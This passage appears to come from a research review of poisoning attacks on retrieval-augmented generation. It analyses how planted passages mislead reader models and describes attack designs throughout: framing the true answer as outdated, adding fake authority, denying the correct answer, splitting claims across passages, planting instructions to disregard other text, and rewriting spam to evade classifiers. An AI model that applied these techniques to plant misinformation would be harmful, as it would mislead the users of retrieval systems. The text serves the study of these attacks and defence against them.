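LLaMA-2-7B was therefore probably a somewhat worse writer than GPT-4. The data are consistent with Vicuna-7B scoring the same as GPT-4 or a few points lower. The samples are too small to reveal moderate differences on any one dataset. On MS-MARCO, a weaker writer would have had to score 0.81 or less for a standard statistical test to distinguish it from GPT-4.

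### Substring matching against human judgement

All of these figures rely on substring matching. Zou and colleagues compared it with their own reading of the answers from five reader models, using GPT-4's passages on Natural Questions. The table gives both scores.

| Reader model | Black-box, substring | Black-box, human | White-box, substring | White-box, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
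| GPT-3.5 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Substring matching gave the higher figure in eight of the ten comparisons and was 2.8 points higher on average. It wrongly counts answers as successes when they present the target answer as true only in a fictional world, but it can also miss real successes. For example, it recorded a failure when the target answer was the digit 2 and GPT-4 replied that a series had "two seasons".

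PaLM 2, the reader in the test of weaker writers, is the only model for which the human scores were higher than the substring-matching scores in both settings. This is some evidence that the high ASRs in that test don't come from the scoring rule. But the researchers judged only answers to GPT-4's passages by hand, and another writer's passages might mislead the reader differently. If the examples stopped the weaker models from using fictional settings, substring matching would favor GPT-4 over them, and LLaMA-2-7B's real disadvantage would be smaller than it looks. If those models wrote muddled text that led the reader to mention the target answer without endorsing it, substring matching would favor them instead. Either effect could easily be as large as the one or two points by which Vicuna-7B trailed GPT-4 in the black-box attack.

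### Few-shot prompting and health misinformation

Research on health misinformation comes closer to the missing comparison because it includes writers with and without examples. Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, had language models write false health articles to outrank accurate ones in a search engine. Their questions about treatments, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health, came from two public test collections in which assessors had already labelled real web documents as helpful or harmful.

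Their method, few-shot adversarial prompting, gives the language model harmful documents written by people as examples. One version uses up to three documents on the same question, and the other uses three on unrelated questions. For comparison, a method they call the Liar attack gives the model no examples, only the question, its description and the false position to argue for.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, then tested how these documents affect six reader models, all newer than any reader in PoisonedRAG: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Phi-4 and LLaMA-3-8B. They gave each reader the question with a single document as context, assuming that retrieval had already succeeded. A separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer took the medically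 correct side. A second judge agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.90 on the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 on the others.

The figures below are the percentage of correct answers to neutrally worded questions, averaged over the six readers, so a low figure means a successful attack. They do not equal 100 minus the ASR, because an answer that takes neither side also counts as incorrect.

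| Document given to the reader | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 89 |
| Harmful, written by people | 37 | 67 |
| Few-shot, examples from other questions | 20 | 55 |
| Few-shot, examples from the same question | 5 | 35 |
| No examples, false position stated | 2 | 21 |

The documents written without examples misled all six readers most, on both sets of questions. After reading one, GPT-5 answered 2.6% of the general health questions correctly, and LLaMA-3-8B 0.4%. Both kinds of few-shot document were less misleading than those written without examples, but more misleading than human-written misinformation. The paper's confidence intervals for the few-shot documents are often 10 to 14 points wide, and the real uncertainty is larger because they were calculated as if 229 general health documents were independent, although these cover just 27 questions. The order of the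 methods is still the same for all six readers.

Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that a model given no examples writes more fluent and confident text because it isn't tied to the wording of existing documents. A simpler explanation is that the model given examples didn't always argue for the false side. As Bigdeli and colleagues describe the method, the prompt contains the examples and the new question but doesn't state which position to take, so the model has to infer it. On general health, GPT-4o's documents took the intended position 98.7% of the time when the examples concerned the same question and 85.2% when they concerned other questions. On COVID-19, examples about other questions produced the intended position 67.9% of the time. Documents that didn't argue for the false position could account for most of the 20% of correct answers on general health and over half of the 55% on COVID-19.

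The comparison is therefore between giving a model only examples and giving it only a stated goal. The health results suggest that telling the model exactly what to claim matters more than showing it how such claims usually look. They don't show that PoisonedRAG's two examples were useless, because its weaker models were given both the examples and a goal.

Examples helped more with avoiding detection. When Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag adversarial documents, it missed 83% of the COVID-19 documents and 94% of the general health documents that were written using examples from other questions. Without examples, the figures were below 50% and 83%. Adding examples also improved the documents' ranking, up to about five examples.

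Amirshahi and colleagues don't name the writer of their documents. It was probably GPT-4o, the only model for which Bigdeli and colleagues report results with every method. The reader results above therefore say little about weak writers. But the earlier paper also tried a smaller one, an open-weight model with 14.8 billion parameters derived from DeepSeek-R1, and measured how often its documents took the intended false position:

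| Writer model | General health, with examples | General health, without | COVID-19, with examples | COVID-19, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | nearly all | 68% | nearly all |
| DeepSeek-R1 variant, 14.8B | 75% | 75% | 31% | 35% |

The examples here came from other questions. They did not improve the smaller model's accuracy on general health and may have lowered it slightly on COVID-19. The gap between the two models narrowed with examples, but only because GPT-4o did worse. GPT-4o also judged these positions, which could favour its own documents.

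The smaller model's few-shot documents ranked well, beating at least 93% of the helpful ones on average under all four ranking models, though each competed with only about ten documents rather than millions. The model was weaker on the generation condition, but lack of skill may not be the cause. The researchers ran it with a system prompt taken from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both writing models strayed most from the false position on COVID-19, a subject on which developers have trained models to resist misinformation. A model that can write false claims but tends to avoid doing so would produce the same figures.

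## How far the answering model's trust in retrieved text explains the results

Small writer models came close to GPT-4 in PoisonedRAG, possibly because the reader model makes the task easy. Developers build reader models to answer from the passages they receive. If a reader accepts almost any relevant statement, a model with seven billion parameters can supply one about as well as GPT-4 can. The attack's success should then depend mostly on how many false passages reach the reader and what genuine text they compete with.

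The prompts in these experiments encourage that trust. Zou and colleagues tell the reader that the passages are relevant, ask for a short answer based on them, and have it reply that it doesn't know if they contain no answer. The reader prompt in *InceptionRAG* also asks for an answer based on the context. Neither prompt asks the reader to compare the passages with what it already knows or to point out conflicts. If all five passages support the target answer, a reader that follows these instructions has no other answer to give, so an ASR close to 1 is weak evidence that the false text was well written.

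### One to five poisoned passages

Conditions are harder for the attacker when genuine passages are present. With PaLM 2 as the reader, ASR on Natural Questions and HotpotQA rose with the number of poisoned passages among the five, much as it did on MS-MARCO:

| Poisoned passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
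| HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A single false passage therefore determined about half the answers, even though four other passages were retrieved with it. Without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions correctly, so the false passage may have had little to overcome on the other 30%. If the attack succeeded on all of those, it overturned 18 of every 70 otherwise correct answers, or 26%. If it succeeded on none of them, it overturned 48 of every 70, or 69%. On HotpotQA, where the system answered 80% correctly without an attack, the same bounds are 43% and 68%. PaLM 2 gave a lone false passage a lot of weight but didn't always follow it.

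Adding poisoned passages raised the success rate about as much as it would if each passage had an independent 0.48 chance of deciding the answer. Under that assumption, two passages would succeed 73% of the time, three 86%, four 93% and five 96%. The measured rates for Natural Questions are all within four percentage points of these. On HotpotQA, the second and third passages added less than they would under this assumption.

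Each added poisoned passage also replaced a genuine one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeating a claim from the effect of removing text that contradicts it. Zou and colleagues varied the amount of genuine text separately, by keeping five poisoned passages and retrieving more than five passages in total. ASR fell as genuine passages filled the extra places, so repetition alone doesn't explain why ASR rose as poisoned passages were added.

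*InceptionRAG* reran PoisonedRAG with two poisoned passages in a context of ten, the same proportion as one in five. If repetition mattered in its own right, two in ten should produce a higher ASR than one in five. Across three hosted readers, ASR was 47% to 52% on MS-MARCO and 57% to 76% on HotpotQA, slightly or clearly above the one-in-five figures. On Natural Questions it was 32% to 33%, well below the earlier 48%. The two papers used different readers, so the comparison doesn't settle whether repetition matters in its own right, but the proportion of poisoned text predicts ASR fairly well on two of the three datasets.

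### What the reader already knows

An answering model can also draw on its training. The health experiments by Amirshahi and colleagues are the most direct test described so far of whether a model relies on its training or on the retrieved text, because the model received one document and nothing that contradicted it. The six models tested, including GPT-5, could mostly answer the general health questions correctly from training, but they stopped giving those answers after receiving a false document written without examples.

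The same experiments bear on whether answering models favour machine-written text. Misinformation written by people was much less effective than machine-written misinformation, but the generated documents argued for a specified false answer to the exact question, while the human ones were ordinary web pages on the subject. Either the style or the closer fit to the question could explain the gap. PoisonedRAG has a similar confound, because a language model wrote all the false claims while the genuine passages came from Wikipedia and the web. An answering model that favours machine-written text would raise ASR whenever the two kinds compete. Zou and colleagues could have tested for this by having GPT-4 rewrite the genuine passages too, but they left them unchanged.

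What the reader learned in training does sometimes prevail over poisoned text. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, every passage retrieved for the HotpotQA questions under black-box PoisonedRAG was poisoned, yet the reader still answered 13% of them correctly and gave the target answer to 81%. Those correct answers must have come from the reader's training, from a correct answer that the writer had accidentally included in a false passage, or from a lucky guess. In the white-box version of the attack that plants instructions, the reader gave the target answer every time and never the correct one.

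### When the genuine passages are good

PoisonedRAG's genuine passages were often weak opponents, because a passage can resemble a question without answering it. Zhang and colleagues built expanded versions of their datasets by adding texts that contain the correct answer and lie close to the question. The results for black-box PoisonedRAG changed sharply:

| Dataset | Retrieval F1 | Correct answers | ASR |
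|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Natural Questions, expanded | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, expanded | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

F1 here equals the poisoned share of the context, because the attacker planted as many passages as the retriever returned. On the expanded Natural Questions, 48% of the context was still poisoned, but ASR was only 0.11.

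Part of this fall occurred because fewer of the retrieved passages were poisoned. Judging by the PoisonedRAG results, going from 4.8 poisoned passages in five to 2.4 would cut ASR by about a fifth, from the benchmark's 0.62 to roughly 0.50. The loss could be greater if the poisoned passages were unevenly spread across questions. In the extreme case, half the questions would have only poisoned passages and the other half would have none, giving an ASR of about 0.31. The measured ASR was far lower, at 0.11. The reader, the judge and the attack were the same, so the remaining difference must come mainly from what the genuine passages contained.

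This also helps explain an apparent disagreement about whether retrieving more text weakens attacks. Zou and colleagues found that the attack success rate fell once the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions stayed highly effective regardless of how many passages the system retrieved. On the expanded datasets, retrieving more text brought in more poisoned passages without raising the attack success rate. Extra passages seem to protect the answering model if they answer the question correctly, and otherwise seem mostly to add length.

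A reader that trusts its context also trusts the genuine passages in it, which limits the attacker and makes the wording of the false passage matter more. One attack in the benchmark, CorruptRAG-AK, optimises the effect of each passage. On the expanded Natural Questions it reached an ASR of 0.50, more than four times PoisonedRAG's, although its passages took up less of the context (F1 of 0.40). The design of the text made a large difference only when other passages opposed it.

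### Whether stronger readers resist

Model size had no consistent effect on attack success rate (ASR) across the eight answering models tested in PoisonedRAG. Averaged over the three datasets in the black-box setting, ASR was 0.90 for Vicuna-7B, 0.95 for Vicuna-13B and 0.92 for Vicuna-33B. It was 0.97 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.95 for LLaMA-2-13B. But at least 89% of the retrieved text was poisoned on every dataset, so the models had little clean text to compare it with, and any differences in how far they trusted retrieved text would barely show in these results.

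Changing the whole answering system had a clearer effect. Zou and colleagues fed the same poisoned passages to Self-RAG, which trains a model to decide when to use retrieved text and to assess its own output, and to CRAG, which adds a separate evaluator of retrieved documents. Retrieval F1 didn't change, but the attack success rate fell by 12 to 23 points, to between 73% and 87%. An agent that reasons in steps and writes its own search queries gave the attacker's target answer to 72% of the questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO. Part of the agent's advantage may come from retrieval, because its queries can differ from the question the attacker copied into each passage.

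*Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a Qwen model of the same size trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. On 100 MS-MARCO questions, PoisonedRAG's false passages succeeded 58% of the time against the ordinary model and 51% against the reasoning one, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample this small. An attack that planted instructions to disregard the other text succeeded 65% of the time against the ordinary model and 32% against the reasoning one, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The paper's own attack, which presents the false claim in the form of a reasoning process, succeeded slightly more often against the reasoning model, at 61% compared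 with 56%.

They then repeated the comparison on R1-trained readers with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Every attack they tried became less effective as the reader's size increased. All the readers came from one family and had the same kind of training, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than the other size comparisons do.

*InceptionRAG* reports the opposite trend. Its attack splits the false conclusion between two planted passages, neither of which links the target answer directly to the subject of the question, so the answering model has to combine them. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% against LLaMA-2-7B. The paper attributes the gap to weaker reasoning in small models, which often fail to connect the two passages.

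Reasoning ability probably explains some of the difference between Gemini and LLaMA-2-7B, but the ablations suggest other causes. With only the divided claim, the attack succeeded on 42% of the Natural Questions against Gemini. Adding a fixed pair of statements about the passages' authority and logical connection raised this to 50%. Trying variants on the system under attack, with up to 25 queries per question, raised it to 88%. The ablations cover only three hosted models, so LLaMA-2-7B may have failed to draw the inference, or it may have responded less to the added statements and the search for variants. The two models also differ in size and were trained years apart.

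Each comparison below comes from a single study. The figures are ASR, measured on Natural Questions in the first and last rows and on MS-MARCO in the others.

| What the attacker plants | Smaller or non-reasoning reader | Larger or reasoning reader |
|---|---|---|
| False statement, five passages (Zou and colleagues) | Vicuna-7B: 0.88 | Vicuna-33B: 0.91 |
| False statement (Song and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.58 | R1-trained Qwen-7B: 0.51 |
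| Instruction to disregard other text (Song and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.65 | R1-trained Qwen-7B: 0.32 |
| False claim presented as reasoning (Song and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.56 | R1-trained Qwen-7B: 0.61 |
| False conclusion split over two passages (*InceptionRAG*) | LLaMA-2-7B: 0.46 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.88 |

Whether a more capable reader raises or lowers ASR plausibly depends on what the attack needs the reader to do. A reader needs very little ability to accept a false statement made directly. More ability can help it compare the statement with other passages or with its memory, which should lower ASR if either contains relevant information. When the false claim is divided into parts, the attack has no effect unless the reader can combine them, so ability helps the attacker up to that point. A still stronger reader might detect that the conclusion contradicts a genuine passage,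 in which case ASR would rise with ability and then fall. None of these studies tested enough readers to find such a peak.

The results for hosted models in *InceptionRAG* show little sign that newer models are less easily misled by plain false statements. PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on Natural Questions was 33% with GPT-3.5, 32% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 32% with a reasoning version of Grok 4. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded more often with Gemini (76%) than with GPT-3.5 (57%).

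*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) found a wider spread in attack success, from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. An attack counted as successful if the output contained usable instructions for something harmful, such as disabling authentication, that the user's question had already asked for. The answering model can resist by refusing, so its training against harmful requests matters as much as its trust in retrieved text.

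Each model faced only 15 scenarios. GPT-5.3's seven successes out of 15 have a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 70%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each had one more success, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had two more, so only Llama 4 clearly stands apart. GPT-5.3 also ran at temperature 1.0, while the others ran at 0.3. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Automatic matching against the planted text counted 60% of Claude's answers as successful attacks, while a judge model found safety violations in only 6.7%, the lowest rate of the five. Thornton attributes the difference to answers that acknowledge the planted text without providing usable instructions. These results reflect refusals more than how readily an answering model believes a false date or name.

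### Retrieval and persuasion as separate hurdles

Retrieval and persuasion combine by multiplication. Let $\Pr(m)$ be the share of questions for which the retriever returns $m$ poisoned passages, and let $g(m)$ be the success rate on those questions. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\Pr(m)\,g(m)$$

The retriever, the corpus and the poisoned text determine $\Pr(m)$. The reader and the poisoned and genuine passages it receives determine $g(m)$. Song and colleagues use a simpler version based only on whether a poisoned document reached the top five, so ASR is the retrieval rate times the success rate after retrieval.

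PoisonedRAG's passages were retrieved 99% of the time. Once retrieved, they succeeded 58.6% of the time with the ordinary reader and 51.5% with the reasoning one, so persuasion was clearly the harder step. Retrieval was also easy in *InceptionRAG*, where the retriever returned both planted passages for every question in Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and for 95% of those in MS-MARCO. Each passage included a copy of the question.

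Thornton's attack had the reverse problem. It also used two documents, but tuned them to be retrieved for the target question and not for ordinary ones. With a retriever based only on embeddings, both documents reached the top five in 38% of 50 attempts. Adding keyword matching to the retriever cut this to zero. Once in the context, the documents succeeded in roughly half or more of the scenarios with every answering model.

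An attacker who also optimised for keywords got both documents retrieved in all 25 trials. But the documents also turned up for too many ordinary questions, and at most 44% of the attacks also met Thornton's standard for staying hidden. Retrieval is therefore easy for an attacker who knows the target question and doesn't mind being conspicuous, but hard for one whose passages must stay hidden until that question is asked. PoisonedRAG's attacker is the first kind, which is one reason the model that writes its passages needs so little capability.

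### How much of the success rate belongs to the reader

No fixed percentage of ASR can be attributed to the answering model, because the attack needs both a persuasive passage and a model that trusts it. Changing one component at a time gives a better idea of their relative weight. Replacing GPT-4 with LLaMA-2-7B as the writer lowered ASR by an average of five points in the earlier test. Keeping GPT-4's passages and changing the answering system to Self-RAG or CRAG lowered it by two to five times as much. In PoisonedRAG's default conditions, the answering system and the lack of good genuine evidence therefore explain more of the high ASR than the writer's strength does.

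The answering model is still more likely to adopt the target answer from a developed passage than from a bare assertion. Song and colleagues included an attack that states the target answer in a single sentence, which an attacker could produce from a fixed pattern with no language model. The retriever returned it as often as PoisonedRAG's passages, 99% of the time, but it succeeded on only 32% of questions with the ordinary answering model and 24% with the reasoning model. PoisonedRAG's fuller passages, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, raised those rates by 26 and 27 percentage points. An attacker with no language model could therefore achieve about half of the fuller passages' success rate. The experiment does not show whether a small model could have written those passages equally well.

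The missing experiment would pair several writers with several readers and vary the number of poisoned passages and the quality of the genuine ones. Without it, the small gap between writers in PoisonedRAG could mean that small models write almost as persuasively as GPT-4, or that using five poisoned passages, with little genuine text to contradict them, hides the difference. Under the independent-chances model from earlier, GPT-4's ASR of 0.97 on Natural Questions and LLaMA-2-7B's 0.92 would correspond to chances of about 0.50 and 0.40 per passage. The gap would then grow from five points to about ten or eleven if the attacker could plant only one passage.

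## Attacks limited to one passage and what they ask of the writer

PoisonedRAG's five passages can fill all five places in the reader model's context. An attacker who can plant only one passage leaves the other four places to genuine text, some of which may contain the correct answer. The false passage then has to influence the reader model more than the genuine text does, so its argument matters more.

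A lone poisoned passage usually competes with at most two relevant passages, based on a sample of 50 questions from Natural Questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used GPT-4o-mini to judge how many of the five passages retrieved by a clean system were relevant to each question. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four.

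Getting one passage retrieved is still easy. In the same paper's tests, the retriever returned PoisonedRAG's single passage for at least 97% of questions, but ASR averaged 64% over three datasets and four GPT readers. Other reruns with one passage averaged 54% in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), 35% in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and 27% in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*. Scoring rules probably account for part of this spread. *One Shot Dominance* uses substring matching, *ToxicRAG* excludes questions on which the reader already gave the target answer without an attack, and *Logic Hijacking of RAG* requires the reader to endorse the target answer.

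### Five arguments for a wrong answer

PoisonedRAG's passages mostly assert the target answer without mentioning the correct one. Most attacks designed for a single passage also give the reader model a reason to disregard the correct answer.

CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presents the correct answer as out of date. One version, CorruptRAG-AS, inserts the question and the correct and false answers into a fixed text, so it needs no language model. The other, CorruptRAG-AK, uses GPT-4o-mini to reword that text as fluent prose, with one worked example in the prompt and up to five attempts. ToxicRAG, from Lu and colleagues, also presents the correct answer as out of date, but it invents events to explain the change and institutions that accept it.

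AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance*, uses a passage that connects every element of the question to the target answer, then adds an institution's backing and a recent date for authority. In *DenialRAG*, by Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), the passage names the correct answer and explicitly denies it. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* introduced MONOLOGUE in October 2026. Its passage presents the correct answer as formerly right and describes a later correction to the record.

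The table gives the range of ASR over each paper's datasets and readers. $N$ is the passage budget.

| Attack | Writer model | Reader models | $N$ | ASR | Test that varies only the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AS | None (fixed text) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 84–98% | Partial: fixed text against GPT-4o-mini's rewording |
| CorruptRAG-AK | GPT-4o-mini | Same four | 1 | 85–97% | None between language models |
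| ToxicRAG | deepseek-chat | Four open-weight models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 1 | 61–91% | None |
| AuthChain | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 74–90% | Open-source models replaced GPT-4, with "comparable performance" |
| DenialRAG | A language model, called twice | Eight models from four vendors | 1 | Highest of five attacks on Mistral-7B, lower than others on some readers | Main analyses vary components, readers and defences |
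| MONOLOGUE | GLM-4, 9 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-70B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4-14B | 1 | 24–82% | None |

These ranges can't be used to rank the attacks, because results for the same attack vary between papers. AuthChain's ASR on MS-MARCO was 79% in its own paper, with Llama-3-8B as the reader. Lu and colleagues reran it with the same reader and got 53%, but they searched 9,139 clean passages instead of the full 8.8 million. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, the ASR was 33% with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader. That paper does not identify the model that wrote its AuthChain passages, so a weaker writer may have contributed to the drop.

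DenialRAG's results depended strongly on the reader model, though Zhurekbay and colleagues found that the denial was the most influential part of the passage they tested. They scored responses by substring matching, which may favour this design because a passage that gives both answers makes a response more likely to mention both.

In attacks that discredit the correct answer, the writer model also needs to be given or know that answer, which PoisonedRAG does not require. CorruptRAG's attacker can get it by asking the target system beforehand, and MONOLOGUE's attacker does so. ToxicRAG gets it from the writer model. If a small model gets it wrong, the passage argues against that wrong answer instead of the correct one. An attacker could easily avoid this by looking the answer up.

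### Changing the argument while the writer stays the same

*One Shot Dominance* tested AuthChain's two parts separately, with GPT-4 writing both. The comparison is PoisonedRAG, whose original design also uses GPT-4. Each cell gives the mean ASR over six readers, with the share of passages retrieved in brackets.

| Passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 56.2% (97%) | 59.5% (100%) | 44.8% (93%) |
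| Linked evidence only | 61.8% (93%) | 72.5% (99%) | 56.7% (89%) |
| Authority only | 55.2% (65%) | 77.3% (99%) | 58.0% (68%) |
| AuthChain, both parts | 77.8% (94%) | 87.0% (98%) | 81.5% (91%) |

Averaged over the three datasets, ASR rose from 54% for PoisonedRAG to 82% for AuthChain. On Natural Questions, the retriever found the authority part alone for only 65% of questions, which lowered its overall ASR. If every success required retrieval, the authority part succeeded about 85% of the time once retrieved, compared with 66% for linked evidence and 83% for the full passage. The 85% is probably somewhat too high, because substring matching also counts some answers that the attack did not cause. Even so, the authority part seems to be the main reason the model gave the attacker's answer once the passage was retrieved, while the linked evidence kept the passage easy to retrieve.

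Claims of authority helped most when correct documents outnumbered altered ones. The same paper took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from training, altered genuine documents to give a wrong answer, and tested them on three GPT readers with and without authority claims. With equal numbers of altered and correct documents, the claims raised mean ASR from 32% to 61%. With three correct documents for each altered one, they raised it from 9% to 45%. At that three-to-one ratio, GPT-4o followed the altered documents 2.5% of the time without authority claims and 46% of the time with them.

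GPT-4 enhanced the documents behind these figures, so the results do not establish that a weak model could write equally effective ones. They show that correct evidence can nearly eliminate the effect of a plain false statement but leave a better-argued one effective.

CorruptRAG's results extend this to text that no model wrote. For each question, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* added five passages stating the correct answer and had the retriever return ten passages. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 69% to 14%, and the ASR of CorruptRAG's fixed text fell from 97% to 80%. The simpler text remained far more effective because it gave the reader a reason to discount the passages that contradicted it.

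### Whether the argument needs a language model at all

The two versions of CorruptRAG use nearly the same argument, one as fixed text and the other reworded by GPT-4o-mini, so comparing them shows how much a language model adds. It added almost nothing in the original tests, where both versions averaged 92% attack success over four readers and three datasets. That was 28 points higher than PoisonedRAG's single passage, for which a language model composed the false claim.

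The rewording made the text less sensitive to layout. When the question came after the claim instead of before it, ASR on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 78% for the fixed text and from 95% to 87% for the reworded text. The rewording was also meant to influence answers to related questions, which the ASR on the target question does not measure.

Lu and colleagues got a different result when they reran both versions. The reworded text beat the fixed text in all 12 combinations of reader and dataset, by 65% to 45% on average. The 12 results are not independent, because the four readers in each dataset received the same passages, but the average gaps of 16 to 23 points per dataset are still too large to be due to chance. Some of the difference could come from the questions, which may not have been the same in both runs. Retrieval probably does not explain the difference, because poisoned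 text made up a similar share of the retrieved passages for both versions.

The results may differ because the original tests used GPT models as readers, while Lu and colleagues used models with four to eight billion parameters, which may make less sense of text assembled from fixed parts. Differences in how the two teams implemented the attacks could also matter. Neither result requires a strong writer, because the task is to reword two short statements whose content the attacker has already chosen. At most, the 20-point gap measures the difference between using no model and using one that can paraphrase.

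ToxicRAG requires more of the writer, which has to invent events and suitable institutions. But if the writer fails to produce the required format, the program supplies generic text. Small models fail this way more often, so the generic text would help an attacker who used one, though it would repeat the same wording across passages. Lu and colleagues did not report how often deepseek-chat failed this way.

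### A writer with nine billion parameters

MONOLOGUE tests a small model as the writer under the one-passage limit. GLM-4, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, writes the passage and also serves as a stand-in reader to test it. Qwen3-8B, also open-weight, rates how coherent and readable the text is. Both models run on the attacker's own machine. The attacker asks the target system six questions beforehand to learn its current answer and which sources it treats as reliable.

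*Logic Hijacking of RAG* compares MONOLOGUE with its own reruns of earlier attacks, each limited to one passage. A larger Qwen3 model judged the answers, and 98% of the 150 judgements checked manually were accurate. The figures below are mean ASR over the three datasets.

| Reader model | MONOLOGUE | CorruptRAG-AK | AuthChain | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 58% | 51% | 27% |
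| Llama-3-70B | 68% | 65% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 52% | 57% | 56% | 33% |
| Phi-4-14B | 53% | 43% | 55% | 24% |

The writer misled Llama-3-70B, a reader almost eight times its size, as often as it misled the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so an attacker's model does not need to match the reader in size. MONOLOGUE had the highest average on the two Llama readers, but AuthChain and CorruptRAG-AK beat it on Gemma, and AuthChain was slightly ahead on Phi. The paper reports no results for leading hosted models, which might be harder to mislead with this kind of argument.

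A further experiment kept GLM-4 as the writer and varied only the passage's argument. It used 100 questions from Natural Questions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader. The passage omitted the correct answer, denied it, or described it as formerly correct, either with or without explaining what had changed.

| Treatment of the correct answer | No account of the change | With an account |
|---|---|---|
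| Left out | 55% | 60% |
| Denied | 64% | 73% |
| Accepted as formerly right | 65% | 82% |

The argument alone changed the attack success rate by 27 points. Mentioning the correct answer helped the attack in both columns, unlike GPT-4's accidental mentions of it in PoisonedRAG, probably because these passages gave the reader a reason to reject it. The nine-point advantage of accepting the old answer over denying it could be due to chance ($p=0.078$), so the experiment does not settle whether MONOLOGUE's approach is better than DenialRAG's.

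The small writer's ASR fell from 82% to 72% when its drafts were not tested on a stand-in reader. The untested passages often hedged or ended without stating the target answer as settled. In ToxicRAG, by contrast, Lu and colleagues found that the first draft accounted for most of the success and that allowing up to four revisions changed little. Weaker writers may gain more from checks, but the two attacks differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

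Questioning the target system beforehand mattered less than the attack's design suggests. Without this step, ASR was 73% on Natural Questions, 77% on HotpotQA and 41% on MS-MARCO. With it, ASR was 82%, 82% and 40%, and none of the differences is statistically significant. A nine-billion-parameter model writing one passage therefore averaged 64% without access to the target, provided that the attacker knew the correct answer.

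MONOLOGUE did worst on MS-MARCO, where its success rate with Llama-3.1-8B was 40%, compared with 60% for CorruptRAG-AK. The retriever returned MONOLOGUE's passage for 99 of the 100 questions, nearly always in first place, so most failures occurred even though the reader had received the passage. Without an attack, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87 of the MS-MARCO questions correctly, compared with 66 and 68 on the other two datasets, so the correct answers may have been harder to displace. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* suggests that questions dense with keywords favour CorruptRAG's more direct wording. CorruptRAG-AK's lead might also reflect the model that wrote its passages, which the paper does not name, but GPT-4o-mini was enough in the original attack.

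A small local model is therefore enough to mislead these open-weight readers on more than half of the questions with a single passage. None of these studies tested MONOLOGUE's instructions with a larger writer, so it is unknown how much one would strengthen the attack.

### Evidence from outside RAG that the attacker's model matters

By contrast, *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), a study of deceiving text classifiers, concludes that success "highly depends on the generative capabilities" of the attacker's models. The study used language models to rewrite spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news so that another model would label them harmless. The attacker saw the target model's label after each attempt and could revise the text up to eight times.

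The experiments used only two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Each row below gives the share of texts that deceived the target in the paper's main attack.

| Attacker's model | Target | SMS spam | Hate speech | Toxic comments | Fake news | Other spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | 64% | 99% | 86% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | 53% | 93% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 52% | 97% | 75% | 65% | 47% |

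Sultana and colleagues infer that the attacker's model determines the success rate, because in the two rows with GPT-4o as the attacker, the rate hardly changed with the target except on toxic comments. The two rows with Llama-3-70B as the target are a more direct test, because they change the attacker and keep the target fixed. In those rows, GPT-4o did worse than Llama-3-70B on all five datasets, by 20 points on average. If success rose with the attacker's general capability, GPT-4o should have done at least as well.

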